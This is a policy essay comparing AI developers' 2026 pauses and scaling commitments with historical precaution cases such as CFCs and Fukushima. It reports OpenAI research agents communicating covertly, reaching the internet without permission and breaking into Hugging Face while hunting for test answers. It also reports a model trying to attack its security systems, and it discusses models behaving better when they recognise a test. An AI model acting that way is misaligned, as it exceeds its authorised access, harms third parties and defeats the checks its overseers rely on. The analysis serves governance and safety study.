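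Critics read the change as a retreat. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said Anthropic had "walked it back" and called the norm of pausing fragile. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but thought the company was trying its best.

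Another problem with the argument from competition is that any developer can use it, including the one with the weakest protections, so it can excuse everyone at once. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before anyone could learn how much keeping it would hurt the company. The objection to the old policy is more convincing for safeguards that no company can build alone, because a promise to stop until they exist might mean stopping indefinitely.

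### The commitment if Anthropic is in the lead

Anthropic kept a narrower promise for the case in which it is ahead of its competitors. Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, calls this scenario "Anthropic in the lead". It requires Anthropic to have developed, or be about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

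If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as long as needed to get one. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable if it can automate AI research, and there are two tests for this. One is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The speed is compared with progress made without much help from AI. If a normal year brings an improvement equivalent to nine times as much computing power, doubling the speed means two years' improvement in one, equivalent to 81 times (9 × 9) as much.

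In July Anthropic clarified that a model meets the threshold only if overall progress speeds up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI researchers kept it at the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the model would not meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at a steady rate, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

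To end a delay, Anthropic would need to show that neither outsiders backed by a powerful state nor its own staff, up to the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself was unlikely to cause one. AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence, so Anthropic would also have to consider whether they had manipulated it.

Appendix A contains a related promise for when competitors are careful. The table sets both beside the case that neither covers.

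| Situation once highly capable models exist or are imminent | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
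| A less careful competitor is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay |

A third promise, to try to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better at similar cost, does not necessarily involve a delay.

The case in the last row may well be the most likely. The first two commitments also apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. A company usually knows less about its competitors' unreleased models than about its own, and if the evidence about them is ambiguous, neither commitment applies. Nobody outside Anthropic decides whether the lead still exists.

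Since version 3.1 (April 2026), the policy has stated that in cases its commitments do not cover, Anthropic may still hold back a model and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This could apply to the last row of the table, but Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) communicating in unauthorised ways and accessing the internet when they were not supposed to.

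On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for this response did not know the agents had a message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI had the warning internally, as TEPCO had its wave estimate, but the people who could stop the work did not recognise it.

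Less than two weeks after the June alert, agents entered another company's systems while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police before 20 July, when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests.

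This was a small harm by OpenAI's framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also have been cheap to prevent. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported experts' estimates that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. If stopping the evaluation in June had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), even a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a $4 million loss would have justified it. This calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face and the later delays.

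OpenAI has since given responders 30 minutes to establish that one of its most serious alerts is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity briefly. In June, the evaluation continued despite ambiguous evidence. Staff on call might reasonably say that they could not stop work for every alert, but this rule applies only to the most serious ones. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its earlier monitors did not cover these evaluations, and it calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

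### What OpenAI paused

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then had a second reason to slow down, because it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model with no part in the July intrusion, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI described the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave an update on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

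| Work affected | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped after the incident, then restarted one by one under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused from 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
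| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's release | Delayed until 3 September |

OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold, and two days after repeating that it was. The hold lasted less than six weeks if it began once OpenAI had traced the intrusion. OpenAI said it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. During the hold, it trained smaller models to study their behavior and test its safeguards, so the hold worked as a staged precaution.

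It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its own promise. Its framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls but continued other Astra training. It formally placed Astra at the Critical level only on 1 September, when it also announced that it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. On a strict reading, the framework never required a halt, because Astra formally reached the Critical level on the same day that OpenAI met the condition for continuing.

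That reading seems too harsh. DuPont waited for conclusive tests before doing anything, whereas OpenAI began to restrict work on Astra when it merely could not rule out the danger. The weakness is that OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, tested the model, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. It was also rewriting the framework while applying it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that some outside experts thought the research model behind the July intrusion might already have been at the Critical level. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of Nolan's report, but it had taken that model out of use.

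### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did say that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A developer with a fixed supply of computing power that spends 20 units on monitoring for every 100 on the work itself gets about 17% less of that work done, equivalent to stopping it for two months a year. For that part of OpenAI's research, permanent monitoring therefore causes a greater loss of work than the two-week pause, although it covers only some workloads and the computing power it needs varies between them.

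According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said in December that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards work before crossing agreed capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass the check.

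It is hard to tell how much the pause improved safety. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems while assigned a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the July intrusion, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes these large improvements partly to research that began long before the summer, so they do not measure the effect of the pause. The stronger isolation and wider monitoring are more clearly results of the pause.

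### Before harm or after it

OpenAI acted too late to prevent the July intrusion, but with Astra it acted on uncertain evidence, before any known harm, and finished its safeguards before release. It is unclear whether it would have done as much without the intrusion. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI wrote in its own posts that the first stoppages came immediately after the incident, well over two weeks before the finding about Astra, and that the two-week pause was partly to allow time to strengthen its training environments. It also called the incident a "warning shot". The most plausible account is that a small harm made OpenAI willing to interrupt its work to guard against a larger one.

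Supporters gave the company credit for slowing down at all. Forlini said it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She thought pauses should give developers enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety rather than last for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes both. Freedman added that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check its own models.

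Sceptics saw less restraint in the same events. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked against state proposals to require outside audits while its leaders warned of danger.

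Events in the following week give the sceptics some support. On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Two days later OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The slowdown had delayed some work by weeks, but OpenAI was plainly still at the frontier. This also weakens the claim that a company cannot pause even briefly on its own without falling behind, though it has much less bearing on a year-long pause.

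### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A day later thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and called the statement the most important open letter in years. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

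The signatories worried that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that the world lacked the means to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to do so.

"Pacing the Frontier" did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one later, with support from a third party. "Pacing the Frontier" also did not define how pacing would work or name a capability that should trigger it, so developers had nothing to comply with. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had listed the experiments they wanted to defer, which let anyone see who was complying.

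The request is better understood as one for preparation. A coordinated slowdown might take years to arrange, just as DuPont's substitutes for CFCs took years to develop, so the work has to start before there is proof of danger. Working out how to verify a slowdown takes little effort compared with carrying one out, and it commits nobody to doing so. The request was therefore sound even for someone who doubted that a pause would ever be necessary.

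The signatories wanted governments involved because developers face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each fears losing ground if it slows down and the others do not. A promise to slow down helps only if rivals can check that others are keeping it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that he raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult.

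Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead talks on AI with China, gave the administration's most direct response on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

The statement's signatories wanted an international effort because a pause by one country might fail, so Bessent was answering a demand they had not made. His objection also depends on a prediction about China that the talks could have tested. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that the American position might change if China cooperated, but might also stay the same whatever China did. It urged the two governments to start by agreeing on what would count as a genuine security threat and setting up a channel for urgent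 warnings.

The administration had already slowed some American companies by other means. Over the summer it used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use finished models, but the companies could keep training more powerful ones.

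## What separated early action from late action

The table compares the five historical cases with the recent pauses at AI companies. The last column covers OpenAI because Anthropic has not reported a halt under its own policy.

| | Atmospheric ignition | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Fukushima Daiichi | Swine flu | OpenAI's pauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | Summer 1942 | June 1971 | 1974 | July 2002 | February 1976 | Late May 2026 |
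| First partial measure | None beyond calculations | December 1971: Berg stops his experiment | March 1978: US ban on most sprays | None of substance | March 1976: decision to make the vaccine | July 2026: halt to some research runs |
| Full measure | None | July 1974: moratorium | 1996: end of production in industrial countries | None before the accident | October 1976: mass vaccination | None; other development continued |
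| Who held the evidence | A few physicists, in secret | The researchers, who published their concerns | University and government scientists, later DuPont too | TEPCO's engineers; the 2002 warning was public | The CDC and its advisers | OpenAI's staff |
| Who paid, or would have paid | The Allied war effort | Researchers and their funders | Producers and users | TEPCO and its customers | Taxpayers, and people the vaccine injured | OpenAI |
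| What settled the question | Measured reaction rates, after the war | Feeding tests and the polyoma experiments, 1975 to 1979 | Measurements of chlorine and ozone, 1987 to 1988 | The tsunami | A winter without an epidemic | Nothing yet |
| Did the danger prove real? | No | Not for the standard laboratory bacteria | Yes | Yes | No epidemic came | A small harm occurred; the larger danger is unproven |

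The first partial measure came 41 days after the first warning for swine flu, about two months after for OpenAI, six months after for Berg and almost four years after for CFC sprays. TEPCO did nothing substantial in more than eight years.

The physicists who wanted measurements of nitrogen fusion in 1942 did not get them until after the war. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that summer that they needed more experiments, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The experiments showed that the nuclei fused less readily than Teller's team had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

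### Strength of the evidence

In these cases, how early people acted had little to do with how strong the evidence was. American regulators banned CFC sprays before anyone had measured an ozone loss, and the biologists called their moratorium with almost no data. Fukushima is the clearest example, because TEPCO had a calculated wave height for its own site and still waited.

The strength of evidence is hard to compare between cases. Most of the advisers in 1976 privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, and they feared it would come the next winter. The 2002 earthquake evaluation implied a roughly 6% chance of a large earthquake off Fukushima over 30 years, or about 0.2% a year. Someone who looked only at probabilities might therefore have hurried in 1976 and taken longer in 2008.

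Prior beliefs can also make weak evidence look strong. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the Fort Dix outbreak fitted three widely held theories about flu, including one that deadly strains return every sixty or seventy years. Evidence against the danger had less effect. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The trial was too small to prove much, but the American officials knew of the result and carried on.

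Evidence did influence individual organisations. DuPont's managers changed course within days of the ozone panel's report in 1988, and OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents had broken into another company. Stronger evidence seems to be a better explanation of when a given organisation acts than of which organisations act early.

Organisations also demand different amounts of proof. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Doubt led TEPCO's managers to wait but President Ford's experts to favour action.

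### Cheap substitutes

CFCs provide the cleanest test of whether cheap substitutes bring earlier action, because the chemistry and the evidence were the same for all their uses. Most spray makers switched to cheap alternatives before the 1978 ban, while refrigerator makers, who had none, kept using CFCs into the 1990s.

Fukushima again fits the pattern worst. The doors and barriers at Tokai Daini were cheap, and TEPCO could have fitted similar ones. But TEPCO may have had more than money to consider, since it feared that visible improvements would make people doubt the existing plant.

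The recombinant DNA moratorium doesn't fit well either. Biologists had no substitute for the experiments they deferred. The halt was tolerable because it was short and narrow in scope.

A substitute also limits the damage if the alarm proves false. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, for almost twenty years after safety concerns arose in the late 1960s. International reviews later judged irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner argue that the delay had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

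### Knowledge and power

A danger may go unaddressed because the people who see it can't stop the work. CHE's (2013) slides on the European Environment Agency's studies of early warnings describe the relationship between knowledge and power as central to the second volume.

Robert Pollack, who first objected to the SV40 experiment, had no authority over it, but he could telephone Berg, who had that authority. TEPCO's tsunami engineers, by contrast, rarely got to discuss the danger with Muto. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board.

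DuPont is the worst fit for the idea that knowledge and authority lead to early action. It had its own atmospheric scientists, complete control over its factories and a public promise to stop, yet it took thirteen years to announce a CFC phase-out. An organisation that can see a danger and stop contributing to it may not want to if stopping costs it money. The swine flu officials also had knowledge and authority, but they used them to start vaccinating when they should first have reassessed the odds.

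Giving the decision to a regulator removes the profit motive, but researchers disagree about how cautious regulators are. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that they are too cautious, because people blame them when something they approve goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well. Hansen and Tickner cite research suggesting that they are not cautious enough, because an agency that acknowledges a danger invites demands that it act, and the affected industry may accuse it of hysteria.

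Both accounts can be right, because the easiest course for a regulator is usually to do nothing. Doing nothing stops a new drug trial, which can't start without approval, but it lets a nuclear plant that is already running continue until someone orders a change. In the 1970s, researchers with NIH grants couldn't do some experiments until they had certified bacteria. The Japanese nuclear regulator let Fukushima Daiichi keep running without intervening, as it was free to do.

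### Triggers fixed in advance

Only the AI companies published anything close to a full trigger, so there is little evidence on whether publishing one helps. The nearest historical example is the American task force whose advice on CFCs depended on what the National Academy of Sciences found. A ban on CFC sprays followed, but sprays were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, so it's unclear how much the trigger contributed.

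Compton's reported limit on the odds of igniting the atmosphere is a much weaker example. Horgan quotes Pearl Buck's 1959 article, in which Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Even if Buck reported him correctly, the limit appeared in print fourteen years after the test, so nobody could have held him to it in 1945.

Anthropic's policy gives the idea some support, since the company added its level 3 safeguards without proof that it needed them. OpenAI's first stoppage, in July 2026, fits the idea worst. It followed an actual intrusion, and OpenAI had not found that any model had reached the company's Critical threshold. Both companies also rewrote their triggers while using them, so it is hard to say what the original triggers would have achieved.

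Deadlines may have mattered as much as any of these four factors. Vaccine makers needed a decision before farmers slaughtered their roosters. The biologists of 1974 had a conference to prepare for, and a court settlement required the EPA to decide about CFCs by late 1987. TEPCO's study had no deadline. But a deadline forces a decision, not necessarily a cautious one. At Trinity, the approaching Potsdam conference was a reason to go ahead with the test.

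### Taking the cheaper step first

In most of these cases, people could take a smaller step before the full precaution, and those who did usually chose well. The biologists deferred two types of experiment and continued other work. American regulators banned sprays first and left refrigerators alone. The operator of Tokai Daini had fitted the plant's doors before finishing the wall around its pumps. In 1976 the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak.

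Sometimes the first step is enough. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have raised the risk of botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals within a year after the department began its monitoring programme.

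A first step fails if it makes people stop worrying too soon. If a ban on sprays removes half of all CFC emissions and the other half grows by 5% a year, emissions return to their old level in a little over 14 years. Something like this happened in the 1980s, although the ban was not the only reason people lost interest.

Taking a precaution in two steps also fails if the danger arrives before the second step is finished. In the 1957 flu pandemic, according to Hansen and Tickner, health workers had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began. The CDC had that experience in mind in 1976 when it resisted storing the vaccine. Similarly, TEPCO could not have finished a breakwater at Fukushima in time. Before relying on a second step, an organisation needs to know how long that step takes and how much warning it will get.

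A study counts as a first step only if something else lowers the risk in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner recommend that research supplement protective measures rather than be treated as one. TEPCO's referral to the Society of Civil Engineers did the opposite, because it also delayed protective work on the rest of the plant.

The opposite mistake is to take the second step just because the first has been taken. Officials in 1976 came under pressure to use the vaccine once they had it.

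A halt can also prevent people from learning whether it is necessary. AI Impacts describes this problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opponents cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but they have also blocked even small experiments that could provide some. The biologists avoided this problem because NIH let its own scientists run the polyoma tests.

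### Learning from a few famous cases

Six cases are too few to test four explanations properly. If an explanation is worthless, so that each of five cases is as likely to fit it as not, at least four of the five will still fit about 19% of the time. With four such explanations, each independent of the others, there is a 56% chance that at least one will fit this well.

The cases are also famous, usually because of how they ended. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that several studies of AI governance examine the same few years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, so together those studies provide only one case.

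Sampling cases more fairly can change conclusions about precaution. Writers had long used prominent examples to argue about whether Europe or the United States takes more precautions. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, called case studies chosen for convenience or prominence "an invitation to bias and error". They drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled, and scored how strictly each side regulated them from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

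In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) considered five explanations for the pattern of precaution in the two places, including political systems, legal systems and trade protection. None fully accounted for it, and they concluded that the context of each risk mattered more.

Hindsight distorts the cases that do get studied. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events, told some of them the outcome, and asked how likely it had been. Those who knew the outcome tended to think it had been more predictable. Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that he had drawn on a history of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to pick out from the noise.

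FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment, of which two failed and one succeeded. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than about 73% of the people who didn't know it did. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, including court judgments and safety engineering, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they would have known at the time might.

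It is fair to judge TEPCO's managers by the estimates they had in July 2008, some of which were reassuring, and to separate the decision from its result. Making the swine flu vaccine was sensible even though no epidemic came. Hansen and Tickner, who class the programme as a false alarm, say that even with hindsight it was not obviously an overreaction. An organisation can also make a bad decision without suffering for it. If the tsunami had come fifty years later, TEPCO's delay would have been just as poorly reasoned, but few people would have heard of it.

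Successful precautions, such as the doors at Tokai Daini, often get little attention because nothing happens. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, makes a similar point about technologies. People remember the dangerous weapons that countries built but mostly forget the ones they proposed and dropped. Counting only the well-known cases therefore makes restraint look rarer than it is.

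Organisations face the same difficulty with their own history. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, point out that organisations have to both agree on what a rare event meant and interpret it correctly, and that these aims can conflict. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* adds that people faced with such events tend to rely on wishful thinking and their existing beliefs. People can always find a case that supports their view of precaution, such as Fukushima for it or swine flu against it.

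### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency tried to assemble a wider set of cases in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, published in 2001, covers only warnings that people ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The second volume includes five cases in which a quick response to a warning proved beneficial, according to PreventionWeb.

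Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume examines alleged false alarms, drawing on a study first published as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The study covers 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

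| Verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody had regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution created a different risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Swine flu was one of the four false alarms, and ozone depletion was among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

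The numbers do not support such a confident conclusion. If we exclude the 24 cases in the third, fourth and fifth rows and assume that regulators acted in the other 64, false alarms make up 4 of those cases (6%) if every unsettled risk proves real, and 36 (56%) if none does. Cox (2007) also objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study counted some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes.

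False alarms can also be expensive. The swine flu programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and legal and administrative costs probably brought the total to roughly $100 million, about as much as the vaccinations had cost. But the programme also left behind a national disease-monitoring system and much better knowledge of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

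Another count found far more false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 American controversies over the dangers of technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Mazur counted warnings whether or not anyone had acted on them, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

He also looked for early signs of whether a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from government officials or campaign groups. Heavy publicity made no difference. Judging warnings by their source would have worked for CFCs and swine flu but failed for recombinant DNA, where respected scientists raised a false alarm, and for Fukushima, where the warning came from a government body.

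### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts investigated three valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even research on it. Several countries have restricted nuclear power. During the covid pandemic, companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to speed up vaccine trials, though doing so might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

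None of the three cases had a cheap substitute that gave the same benefit, which is evidence against the idea that restraint depends on one. AI Impacts puts more weight on social norms, especially where regulators enforce them. It also has a serious doubt about its own cases, because although society as a whole would have gained, it is unclear whether any company or government could have captured enough of the gain to be strongly tempted.

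AI Impacts does not assume that restraint was wise. It thinks the slow growth of nuclear power and the delay to covid vaccines have each cost thousands of lives. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as another plausible case of restraint, but the group has not investigated it.

Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further study. For example, countries dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. But Maas finds only a few cases in his essay where people held back because of genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. Others resulted from cost, infighting or chance. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

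## What carries over to a leading AI developer and what does not

A frontier AI developer considering a pause has some of the same problems as TEPCO or DuPont. Experts dispute the danger, waiting may make it worse, and the company would have to pay for the precaution itself. But AI models change much faster than a coastline or a refrigerant, and their developers compete across borders, so most lessons from the historical cases need adjusting for AI.

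### Checking the safety argument

Ord wanted a second team to check the Manhattan Project's ignition calculation from scratch. Some AI developers now allow something similar. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR also assessed part of the company's August risk report, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that checks only its own work could easily miss such a disagreement.

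An outside team has a harder job with AI than it would have had with the bomb, because nobody can calculate an upper limit on what a trained model might do. In the nitrogen calculation, the physicists could assume that every energetic collision caused fusion and still show that the bomb was far too weak to ignite the atmosphere. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of improvement as a sign that a model is highly capable, but estimates of that pace fall on both sides of the threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica reports that the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

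Nitrogen also behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous and has a test that catches 90% of dangerous models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1.1%, and if it also passes a second team's independent test, to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of all dangerous models would recognise any such test and behave well. The chance of danger is then 5.8% after one pass and 5.3% after two, so the second team's test adds almost nothing. The team would help more by using a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

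Secrecy also remains a problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Other experts can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

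### Much shorter deadlines for study

TEPCO waited 31 months for a study that had no deadline. A study of AI needs a deadline, and it has to finish in far less time.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time skilled humans need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow about 390-fold in 31 months, and by about 60% in the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic. METR's review of the July models came out in November, roughly one doubling later.

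Unlike the Japan Trench, AI models change while researchers study them. Anthropic's long trial on biological risks gave ambiguous results partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. A developer should therefore decide in advance which later models a study will cover, and what it will do if the study is inconclusive at the deadline.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size is equivalent to more than four months of progress, so a trigger set at a particular task length could go off that much early or late.

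Others doubt that these measurements are a good guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If he is right, developers have more time to study each danger than the 3.6-month figure suggests.

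### Halts between competitors

The biologists' halt in 1974 held partly because the field was small and its members shared many of the same norms and funders. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, which should help, and most of their equipment is in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Their figures appear in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

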